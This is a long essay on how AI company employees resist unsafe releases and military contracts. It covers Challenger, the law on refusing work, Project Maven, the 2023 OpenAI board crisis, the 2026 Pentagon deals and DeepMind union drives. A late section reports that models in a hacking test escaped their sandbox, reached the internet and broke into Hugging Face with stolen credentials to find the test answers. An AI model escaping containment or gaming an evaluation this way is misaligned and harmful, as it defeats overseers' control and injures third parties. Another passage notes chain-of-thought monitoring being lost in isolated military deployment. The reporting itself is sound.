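On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, told NASA that it shouldn't launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from leaking through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that the freezing temperatures forecast overnight would make the seals too stiff to work properly. On the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), gas had got past a seal. The engineers recommended waiting until it was at least that warm.

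NASA's booster managers challenged the recommendation, pointing out that a booster had also leaked on a warm-weather flight. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation without giving the engineers a vote. NASA wanted the new advice in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so a vice president in Utah signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

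The engineers had done nearly everything one could ask of them. They had objected in time, with data, and directly to the customer, but they had no power to stop the launch. McDonald's refusal to sign would have mattered much more if the rules had required his signature in particular. The engineers also had no way to take their objections above the managers in the meeting. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who gave the final approval didn't know about the dispute.

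An independent reader might also have helped. The argument that night was mostly about the flights with damaged seals, which had launched in both warm and cold weather. The commission later looked at all the flights and found damage on every one of the coldest launches but on only a few of the many warmer ones. Someone with no stake in the launch date could have made the same comparison in an evening.

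The engineers said later that NASA had in effect asked them to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe. The researcher with the unfinished tests could not meet that standard, because the researcher's concern is that the evidence is missing. A rule requiring tests with the final safeguards before a model is released would put the burden of proof on the people who want to release it. It would also help a timid researcher, who could point to the rule instead of winning the argument.

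Harrison notes that NASA now separates technical authority from programme authority. Engineers can therefore take a safety dispute up a chain of command that isn't responsible for the schedule. At frontier AI companies, as far as outsiders can tell, the power to delay a release lies with executives and boards, who are also responsible for revenue. The nearest equivalent to NASA's arrangement would be a head of testing who had to approve every release in writing and whom only the board could overrule or dismiss.

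### Warnings that nobody can check

All these comparisons are imperfect because a researcher who warns about an AI model may never find out whether the warning was right. In other industries, investigators can usually establish afterwards whether a company falsified its accounts or a seal failed. Within months of the Challenger accident, it was public knowledge that Thiokol's engineers had been right.

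Suppose a researcher correctly says that a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. Nineteen times out of twenty, no disaster happens, and colleagues conclude that the researcher worries too much. After five equally accurate warnings about five models, there is a 77% chance that none of the releases has caused a disaster. A company that judges its safety staff by whether their warnings come true will learn to ignore people whose risk estimates are accurate.

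The famous cases also mislead in the other direction. People remember the Challenger engineers' objections because the shuttle was destroyed, but few remember objections to launches that went well. The fraud study likewise covers only alleged frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how often companies ignored employees who spoke up, or how often those employees were mistaken.

Nuclear regulation is probably the closest comparison, since panels at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also have to judge an engineer's reasoning about accidents that will most likely never happen. But nuclear engineers have decades of data on how pumps and valves fail, and they largely agree on how to calculate the risks. Two equally competent AI researchers can look at the same test and disagree about whether a model that planned a convincing cyberattack would help a real attacker. The NRC also doesn't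 sell reactors, so its managers have much less to lose than an AI company's executives if they admit that a dissenter has a point.

Some warnings about AI are easier to check than others. A team can repeat a cyberattack test in a few days, but nobody can run an experiment to see whether a release would make companies race harder over the next five years. Before the team repeats the test, the researcher who objected to the release and the manager responsible for it could each write down what result would change their mind. The researcher might agree to drop the objection if the model fails all fifty attempts with the final safeguards in place, and the manager might agree to delay the release if it succeeds in two of them.

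## Refusing together: Project Maven, OpenAI's board in 2023 and military contracts in 2026

If the repeated tests go badly and the manager still wants to release the model, the researcher can refuse to sign the test report. Someone else may then sign it, as a vice president at Thiokol did when Allan McDonald refused. A refusal is much harder to work around when the people who could take over refuse too. Staff at Google and OpenAI have tried this several times since 2018. The most complete victory was in 2023, when OpenAI's staff defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

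### When the law protects a refusal

American safety law gives employees a narrow right to refuse dangerous work. It comes from a Labor Department regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12, which covers someone who must choose between not doing a task and "subjecting himself to serious injury or death" from a hazard at work, in the wording quoted by Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the rule. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* and the regulation itself, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), set these conditions:

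- The employee genuinely believes the danger exists.
- The threat to life or health is serious enough that a reasonable person would see it too.
- The danger is too urgent to wait for the authorities to deal with it.
- Where possible, the employee has asked the employer to fix the problem, and the employer hasn't.

The Supreme Court upheld the regulation in 1980. Two workers at a Whirlpool factory had refused to go out on a screen from which a colleague had fallen, according to CWA's *Right to Refuse Unsafe Work*. The colleague had died less than two weeks earlier. Whirlpool sent the two men home without pay for the rest of the shift and put reprimands in their files. The justices sided with the workers unanimously, but the rule gives workers only limited protection. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall*, employees may avoid conditions that gravely endanger "their own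 safety", but they can't order the employer to correct the hazard, and the employer needn't pay them for the work they refuse.

Danger to the public therefore doesn't qualify. Signing the report wouldn't put the researcher with the cyberattack tests in danger, even if the model later helped someone shut down a hospital.

Congress has gone further for some transport workers. According to OSHA, seamen can refuse duties that they reasonably fear would seriously injure the public, and truck drivers have a similar right. These laws work partly because the person who refuses controls the hazard. An unsafe ship stays in port if nobody will sail it, but a tester who refuses to work on an AI model can rarely stop its release.

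California's Labor Code is more useful because it forbids employers to punish someone for refusing to take part in an activity that would break a state or federal law. SB 53 prohibits large AI developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee could refuse to help write one. But if a report admits that nobody has repeated the tests, and the company's framework doesn't require them to be repeated, refusing to sign it is only a disagreement with the manager, which this protection doesn't cover.

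An employee can also object on grounds of conscience. Federal discrimination law requires employers to accommodate religious beliefs unless doing so would substantially burden the business, and it treats some moral convictions as religious if people hold them the way others hold religious beliefs. A pacifist might get a transfer away from weapons work. The law would probably not help someone who thinks a release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, because that is an estimate of risk and has little to do with faith.

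Professional codes set higher standards for engineers than the law does. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers requires members to notify their employer and any other appropriate authority if their judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life. Under the software engineering code of two computing societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, engineers should approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. That rule fits AI researchers' position almost exactly. But hardly any of them hold an engineering licence that they could lose for ignoring the code, and their managers have no duty to respect it.

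Courts have been wary of such codes too. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), a doctor refused to keep developing a medicine for infants and others because it contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. New Jersey's highest court accepted that a professional code could sometimes protect an employee from dismissal, but ruled against her. The company couldn't test the drug on people without the regulator's permission, and the judges feared chaos if one researcher could decide, on grounds of conscience, whether a project continued.

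That fear is reasonable when a single person could stop a project, but it is a weaker objection to letting people withhold their own signature while the project goes on. The court also relied on there being a regulator between the laboratory and the patients, and usually no one has similar powers to protect an AI company's users.

No frontier AI company is known to give its staff a formal right to decline tasks for reasons of conscience. Managers often let people change teams, but that is a favour they can withdraw. Even a formal right would protect the employee more than the public, because the company could give the work to someone else. American law lets nurses refuse to assist with an abortion, for example, but the hospital can assign another nurse.

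In the US, employees who refuse work together get some extra legal protection, though less than they might expect. Federal labour law protects most employees who aren't supervisors when they act jointly over pay or working conditions. It gives much weaker protection to protests about what the company sells or to whom. It also generally doesn't protect a "partial strike", in which employees keep working and drawing pay but refuse selected tasks. Ten testers who all refused to sign a report but did the rest of their jobs could count as partial strikers.

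### Project Maven

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Most of Google's staff found out the following year. About 4,000 of them signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google wouldn't renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles for AI that ruled out weapons.

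A much smaller group actually refused to do work. Bloomberg reported at the time that nine engineers declined to build an air gap, a security feature that would have kept government data physically separate from other customers' data. Google needed the feature to compete for sensitive military work, but managers postponed it. Nine people could delay it because they were the ones who would have had to build it.

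The signatories made up almost 5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The contract they opposed was small at first, worth no more than $15 million according to press reports, although internal emails had predicted that the work could grow to $250 million a year. Google was competing hard for AI researchers, and losing even a few dozen of them would have hurt the company.

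The protest kept Google out of Maven, but Palantir took over the work, and the programme has since grown to $13 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. The military has reportedly used it to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly. Employees who wanted no part in such work got their wish for several years, but those who hoped to prevent it delayed the Pentagon at best.

The 2018 protesters also won the principles, in which Google said it wouldn't design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that this showed why voluntary guidelines can't replace law. By then Google had won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and it later supplied its Gemini models to three million defence personnel, according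 to The Next Web. Because the prohibitions were company policy, Google could remove them without asking the protesters. A term in the protesters' employment contracts would have been harder to remove.

Staff at DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, had reason to feel this more strongly. At the sale, DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise that the military would never use its technology. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how others used it, but TIME reported that the board met only once. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They made up roughly 5% of its staff (GZERO Media, *Deep conflict at DeepMind*), about the same share as had signed over Maven. Three months later one of them told TIME that they had received "no meaningful response from leadership".

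Google had also become more willing to dismiss protesters. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google dismissed 28 people within days, and the organisers later put the total at about 50.

### OpenAI's board, November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission, that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and they could remove a chief executive even if investors objected. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and said little else. The other two directors were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned that evening.

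By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who had all voted to dismiss him, left the board. Sutskever, the chief scientist, had signed the employees' letter after the vote.

Microsoft made the employees' threat to quit believable. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. The employees' letter said Microsoft had promised a place for everyone at OpenAI, and another Microsoft executive publicly offered to match their pay. Ordinarily an employee who threatens to quit risks months without a salary, and a visa holder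 risks having to leave the country, but these employees had an offer from a company that already had the computers they needed.

They also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and his return made it likely again. So, unusually, the employees with the most equity had the strongest financial reason to rebel. Many no doubt also trusted Altman or thought the directors had acted recklessly, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered.

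The board's silence made the letter easy to sign. Over the weekend, the directors gave staff no example of Altman's dishonesty, and the letter quoted them as saying that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been correct under the nonprofit's rules, but it was a terrible thing to tell people whose jobs and savings were at stake. Once several hundred people had signed, those who hadn't were conspicuous. Business Insider reported the next month that some employees had felt pressure to sign and did not want to work for Microsoft.

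Toner gave her reasons in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had several times given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. She also said that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that two executives brought it evidence of Altman's dishonesty in October 2023. The directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out.

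In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which came to trial in 2026, Sutskever said he had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who became interim chief executive and then backed Altman's return. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year. He said the process was rushed because the directors lacked experience, and that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

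This testimony makes the board's decision look better founded but its preparation look worse. The directors had a long written case against Altman and showed none of it to the 770 people whose cooperation they needed. The directors may have had to protect Murati and others who had confided in them. But they could have prepared a short statement with two or three examples, and they could have asked Murati beforehand whether she would support them publicly.

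A law firm hired by the reconstituted board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary. Toner's complaint about safety processes seems to conflict with that conclusion, though a director who can't rely on what the chief executive says about safety could fairly describe the problem as one of trust.

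Either way, the episode is important evidence about whether employees will act as a check on frontier AI companies. Almost the whole workforce threatened to quit, as a safety advocate might want staff to do before a dangerous release, but they used the threat to reverse the board's decision. Safety staff signed the letter too. Collective refusal serves whatever most of the staff want, and at a company where everyone holds shares, they will rarely want the company to slow down. Any later board that considers dismissing a popular chief executive will also know that staff got this dismissal reversed.

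### The Pentagon's terms in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts allowing "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic already had a $200 million contract that excluded lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until Friday of that week to drop the exclusions, and it refused. The Pentagon then labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally gives only to compromised foreign firms. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. He later gave up part of that demand. Anthropic sued and was still fighting the label in court in May.

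In this case Anthropic itself refused, so its employees didn't have to. Its objection was narrower than many people assumed. Bloomberg found that, during the dispute, the company bid in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. The refusal was risky, but it evidently didn't ruin the company, which listed its shares nine months later.

OpenAI agreed to a deal on the day of the deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff the government was willing to write OpenAI's limits into the contract, including bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Some analysts thought the wording left wide loopholes.

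On 7 March Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior employee, resigned from OpenAI over the deal. Several outlets called her its head of robotics, including The Next Web in *OpenAI's robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026). The Decoder (2026) later corrected this because other people led the robotics and consumer hardware divisions. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) describes her as a member of technical staff who worked on robotics and hardware. Kalinowski said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI had already announced the deal when she resigned, so she could no longer threaten to leave if it signed.

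### One famous engineer or six hundred signatures

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is the best inside account of what happened next at Google. Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, spent months trying to stop Google from accepting the Pentagon's terms. He only outlines private conversations, and admits that readers can't check what he says about them.

Turner thought Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, because AI projects depend on a few people who are very hard to replace. So he concentrated on one of them, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini project. In 2018 Dean had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

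He posted arguments in a DeepMind discussion channel and privately contacted people who reacted with a heart, because he understood that Google disapproved of organising through its large channels. Within a day or two, about 250 staff had signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal without limits. In March, Dean joined researchers from Google and OpenAI in signing a court brief in support of Anthropic, although Google itself had stayed silent.

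Turner then wrote a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned using AI to turn bulk data into files on people who weren't already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would review military contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. If executives overrode the panel, a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose it. Dean didn't take up the idea of leading the panel. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Their juniors were enthusiastic but said an answer would take months.

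On 27 April more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that the signatories included over 20 directors and vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted their warning that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. Within about a day, news emerged that Google had signed a contract for such work.

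The Next Web reports that the contract allows the AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract states that the military "should not" use it for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google can't veto the government's lawful decisions and must help adjust the safety settings on request. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal*, Google defends the agreement as responsible support for national security, with uses such as logistics, translation and cyber defence.

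Turner's objection goes beyond weapons. Google's plans for catching a deceptive model rely heavily on reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He expects the military to run Gemini on isolated computers, where Google's staff can't read this reasoning and nobody else is trained to. If he's right, the customer with the most dangerous uses would have some of the weakest monitoring. This concern about the terms of deployment would apply even if every military use were lawful and humane.

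Turner left on 9 June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of the essay, he infers that Dean never threatened to resign, since otherwise the contract would contain at least one binding limit. This doesn't follow, because Dean might have made the threat without changing the contract. The Pentagon was also unlikely to accept binding limits from Google after punishing Anthropic for insisting on them, so Dean would have needed to persuade Google to walk away, as Turner accepts.

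Dean did leave in August, to launch a startup with three colleagues. Pichai had tried in several meetings to persuade them to stay. So Turner was right that Google badly wanted to keep Dean, but no public evidence connects his departure with the Pentagon.

The staff campaign had one measurable effect, which owed much to the 2018 protests. In March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after those protests, and that the employees' signatures on the Anthropic brief had added to their doubts. Google's reputation as an unreliable supplier could raise the price of a deal or delay it, but it didn't prevent one.

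Google had also withdrawn in February from the drone contest that Anthropic entered. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records show that the decision followed an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). An internal review could apparently still stop a project whose purpose was obvious. Such a review is much less useful for a contract under which the customer buys a general model and decides later how to use it.

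The same problem affects individual refusal. An engineer on Maven could refuse to label drone footage, but one who makes Gemini better at reasoning improves it for both students and the Pentagon, and has no separate military task to turn down. Sofia Liguori, the research engineer who left DeepMind in October, had started out there working on electricity grids. She had no way to refuse only the part of her work she objected to. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, by combining sick leave and holiday.

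### DeepMind's unions

DeepMind staff in London began organising after Google dropped its weapons pledge in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted by 98% in spring 2026 to seek recognition. Only union members voted, so the figure doesn't show what most of the office thinks. The staff want Google to end its work for the US and Israeli militaries, restore the pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

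Google declined to voluntarily recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite, but agreed to talks through Acas, the public mediation service (Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). A CWU official said management then treated the meetings as box-ticking, while Google says it acted in good faith throughout. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that can order a ballot. Their application covers about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

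In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) says the unions would represent 1,200 people if a simple majority of those voting said yes. The organisers hope that more than half the office will vote. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, the unions would represent all 1,200, though only about a quarter had voted for them. The unions could then negotiate, but executives would know how few people might join a strike.

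The bigger difficulty is that Google could then probably still refuse to discuss which contracts it accepts. Its lawyers argue that bargaining covers matters like hours and holiday pay, not contracts, and they seem to be right about the legal minimum. When a British union wins recognition through the statutory process, the employer only has to negotiate over pay, hours and holiday.

A strike might reach further, but British law protects strikes only when the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, then under apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this wasn't a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. A judge in the House of Lords later warned that unions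 can't turn a political dispute into an industrial one just by demanding a new contract term.

The right to refuse may be the DeepMind demand that the unions can press hardest, even though it looks like the most modest. It concerns the employees' own duties, whereas a demand to cancel the Pentagon contract concerns Google's choice of customers. To be effective, the clause would have to let employees refuse to alter a general model for a military customer, for example by loosening its safety settings. It should also forbid managers from counting a refusal against someone in a performance review.

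Organising has become somewhat easier under British law. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that a new right of access has led Google to let another union, Prospect, recruit in those offices. But organising remains risky. One AI engineer is suing Google after handing out leaflets at DeepMind's offices about its work for Israel and urging colleagues to unionise. He says Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, then treated him as having resigned when he hadn't. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Google disputes his account.

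### What gave each group power

| Group | What made its refusal costly | What weakened it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | Almost 5% signed, and the contract was small | Google could change its principles alone, and Palantir took the work | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | Over 90% signed, with jobs waiting at Microsoft | Little, in the five days it lasted | Altman returned and three directors left |
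| Google staff, 2026 | Senior signatories, and officials who remembered Maven | Few signed, and rival companies had agreed to similar terms | Google signed, with non-binding limits |
| DeepMind's unions, 2026 | Scarce skills and a legal process | Google need bargain only over pay, hours and holiday | No ballot yet |

One reason is that a much smaller share of staff took part. The 600 people who signed the Google employees' letter in April 2026 were about 0.3% of Alphabet's staff, compared with almost 5% in 2018. Current and former employees also told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power. DeepMind's researchers have more bargaining power than most Google employees because the company still struggles to replace them.

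Google also had more to lose by giving in to its staff in 2026 than in 2018. In 2018 it could satisfy them by giving up one small contract. By 2026 it had billions of dollars of government business, and the Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its customers. Six other companies had signed up for classified work by early May, so the Pentagon hardly depended on Google. It would be harder for the Pentagon to find a replacement if staff at several companies refused at once, and DeepMind's organisers hope that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic in the UK will copy their campaign.

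OpenAI's staff succeeded so quickly partly because each promised to leave under a stated condition and had another job to go to. In most of their letters, Google employees asked executives to do something without saying what they would do if the executives didn't. Executives can learn from such a letter how many employees are unhappy, but they can reasonably guess that most will stay.

Fear of being first can also hide how much support a refusal has. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the problem in 1978. Suppose ten testers can sign a safety report. One will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if one other person has, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten end up refusing. But if the second tester needs to see two refusals instead of one, nobody follows the first, and management sees only one objector even though the team's views are almost the same as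 before.

Conditional promises would solve this. Each tester could privately tell someone they all trust how many others would have to refuse before they joined in. That person would reveal the names of a group only if it was large enough to meet every member's condition. In the second example all ten could commit at once, since none of them needs more than nine others. They should take legal advice first, because American law offers little protection to people who refuse a single task.

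The team could also make a smaller promise that if one of them refuses to sign a report for safety reasons, nobody else will sign it until the whole team has heard those reasons. In a normal year, most of them would lose nothing by making this promise. The researcher with ten days left would then be much harder to replace with a more agreeable colleague. Management could still overrule the team, but an executive would have to sign the report.

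## Speaking publicly while still employed

Testers who refuse together to sign a report put pressure on their own managers. Employees can also try to persuade legislators, journalists and the public without resigning first. A warning from someone who still works with a company's newest models is harder to dismiss as out of date. But a current employee has more to lose, because the company can fire them and embarrassed managers can stop listening to them.

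In 2025, safety researchers debated on the forum LessWrong whether speaking out was worth this risk. A year later, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter about the pace of AI development.

### A request to safety researchers

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau started the argument by asking people at AI companies to say so publicly if they think the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could well kill everyone, and would prefer an international ban until somebody knows how to build it safely. They wanted these people to speak plainly enough that their colleagues would know their position. They also argued that employees with influence should press their company to let staff speak without punishment, and tell the public if it won't. They said everyone else should praise people who join an AI company and speak out, and be very sceptical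 of the motives of those who join and stay quiet.

Bagiński and Buteau didn't ask anyone to quit. They thought an employee could support a ban that applied to every company and still want their own to win while there was no ban, much as Americans could support arms control without wanting to disarm alone. But governments are unlikely to agree to a ban unless it is widely known that many people would back one, and employees who keep their support private don't help make that known.

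Buteau had already raised this with friends at AI companies. In a conversation he reconstructed from several real ones, a friend accepts that asking for rules that bind every company is more loyal than asking their own employer to slow down alone. The friend still expects colleagues to react badly and worries about being fired.

The advice to distrust quiet employees seems less fair than the rest. Outsiders can't tell a silent employee who supports a ban from one who opposes it. If opponents lose friends for staying silent, they may start to say they support a ban when they don't, which would make all such statements less informative.

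### What Nanda and Soares disagreed about

Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had signed the Right to Warn letter, declined the request. He thought governments were very unlikely to agree to a ban, or to carry one out well if they did. He also thought that even a researcher who wanted a ban would gain little by speaking. The statement would either go unnoticed or annoy some people inside the company because of the trouble it might cause, which would make it harder for the researcher to influence decisions there.

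Nate Soares disagreed. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. He said many policymakers can't tell whether the race and the danger are real, partly because the people closest to the work never say that the world would be better off without it. AI companies often say that AI carries risks, but Soares thought it would sound very different if their researchers asked governments to stop every company, including their own, and explained that they were building AI only because others were allowed to. Several elected officials had told him they'd noticed that nobody at the companies said this.

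Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when scientists as famous as Geoffrey Hinton were already warning the public and the companies' chief executives weren't asking to be stopped. He would have been shocked if more than 50 out of thousands of employees were willing to make such a statement. Many safety researchers sincerely disagree with it, so officials would still see a divided profession. Soares accepted that 50 would be hard to find, but thought a dozen respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say, and eventually what its leaders could say.

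Nanda replied that if the aim was to change the company's culture, there were better ways to do it. A researcher could write an internal memo and share it widely, or post the most alarming examples of AI behaviour in popular chat channels. Capabilities researchers read those channels, but few track what their safety colleagues say in public. Soares conceded that for a little-known researcher this was probably better than a public statement. Nanda conceded in turn that people might draw some wrong conclusions from his recent podcast interview if they assumed he was speaking his mind fully.

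### Permission to talk to the media

Nanda gave his impression of how large companies in general handle interviews, not an account of Google's rules. He said companies let employees appear on podcasts or talk to journalists on the record if they trust them not to produce a damaging headline, and an employee who causes one will stop getting permission. Causing even one can be hard, because communications departments often demand the right to edit a podcast, and the host usually wants to interview other people from the same company. In Nanda's view, giving an interview without permission is a much more serious offence than posting something provocative on social media. Written work can go through a lighter version of the same process. For example, Carlsmith showed his essay about joining Anthropic to its communications staff before he published it.

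Nanda called this a repeated game, meaning that what someone says in one interview affects whether they get another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher expects to give ten interviews, and a careful interview is worth 1. A blunt remark raises an interview's value to 3, but each time there is a 50% chance that the company will allow no more. Being careful in all ten interviews is worth 10. Being blunt every time is worth about 6, because the researcher will give only about two interviews on average. The best plan, worth 12, is to be careful nine times and blunt in the last interview. But people rarely know which interview will be their last, so they can easily put off the blunt remark forever.

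If the remark adds more, say 5, being blunt from the start becomes better than staying careful throughout, with a value of about 12. Nanda and Soares disagreed partly about how much such a remark adds. Soares thought officials would respond strongly if they understood the situation, and Nanda mostly didn't.

Soares had in mind a friendly aside at the start or end of a technical interview, not a two-hour tirade. The researcher would mention that the whole situation is crazy and that it would be better if everyone stopped. If a company withdrew permission over that, he thought, working there was probably much worse than the researcher's next best option. The company would be using its safety staff to reassure the public while stopping them from saying what many experts believe. He also doubted that someone who couldn't get permission for one true sentence would have much influence over a release.

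Nanda thought Soares was reading too much into a media policy. The press office's job is to protect the company's image, and the people who choose training methods or decide on releases work elsewhere and may never have thought about the policy. A researcher can have a lot of influence with them and none with the press office. Media appearances were also a small part of Nanda's own impact. He was more worried that senior figures might start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, and thought the departures from OpenAI and its board's attempt to remove Altman had already caused some of this.

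Soares agreed that large companies are incoherent, and he based his best suggestion on that. He said a researcher who is warned about such a remark should take the warning to someone senior and explain why an aside about extinction differs from one about, say, the company's electricity use. Either the company then allows the remark, which makes speaking easier for the next person, or executives knowingly forbid it, and the researcher learns something important about their employer. This seems right, and it is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But it works best for people like Nanda, whom a company would be sorry to lose.

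A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind said that fear can persist after the reasons for it are gone. At one point this person hardly cared whether they stayed at OpenAI, but was still afraid to do anything that might get them fired. They suggested looking for things to say that would make the company look plainly unjust if it fired someone for saying them.

Soares and Nanda never settled whether better-informed officials would act differently. Soares argued that such officials would make somewhat saner decisions even without a ban. Nanda wanted a reason to think a particular statement would lead to a particular improvement, because he could more easily foresee how speaking out would damage his influence inside the company.

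Some employees answered the request immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI repeated that it seemed really bad to race to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing people, and that he wished everyone could coordinate not to. An OpenAI colleague opposed a ban but defended Gao's right to speak. Someone who did capabilities work at Anthropic called the world's approach to AI incredibly reckless, and said that expressing such views inside the company didn't have particularly serious consequences, though it might elsewhere.

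### The break-in at Hugging Face

The next summer, employees had a concrete accident to talk about. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked other companies during a test of their hacking skills. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and a more capable research model. They escaped from a closed test environment, used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's live systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. They were looking for the answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

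Hugging Face had discovered and contained the intrusion on its own and reported it to the police days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. OpenAI then shut the research model down. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training, and later said the industry might have to pace AI development so that society could adapt.

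OpenAI's disclosure also made it easier for employees to speak publicly, because staff at every company could now point to a serious failure of control without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Before that, they had mostly been limited to offering their own predictions.

### The letter of July 2026

A week later, on 28 July, employees of several frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

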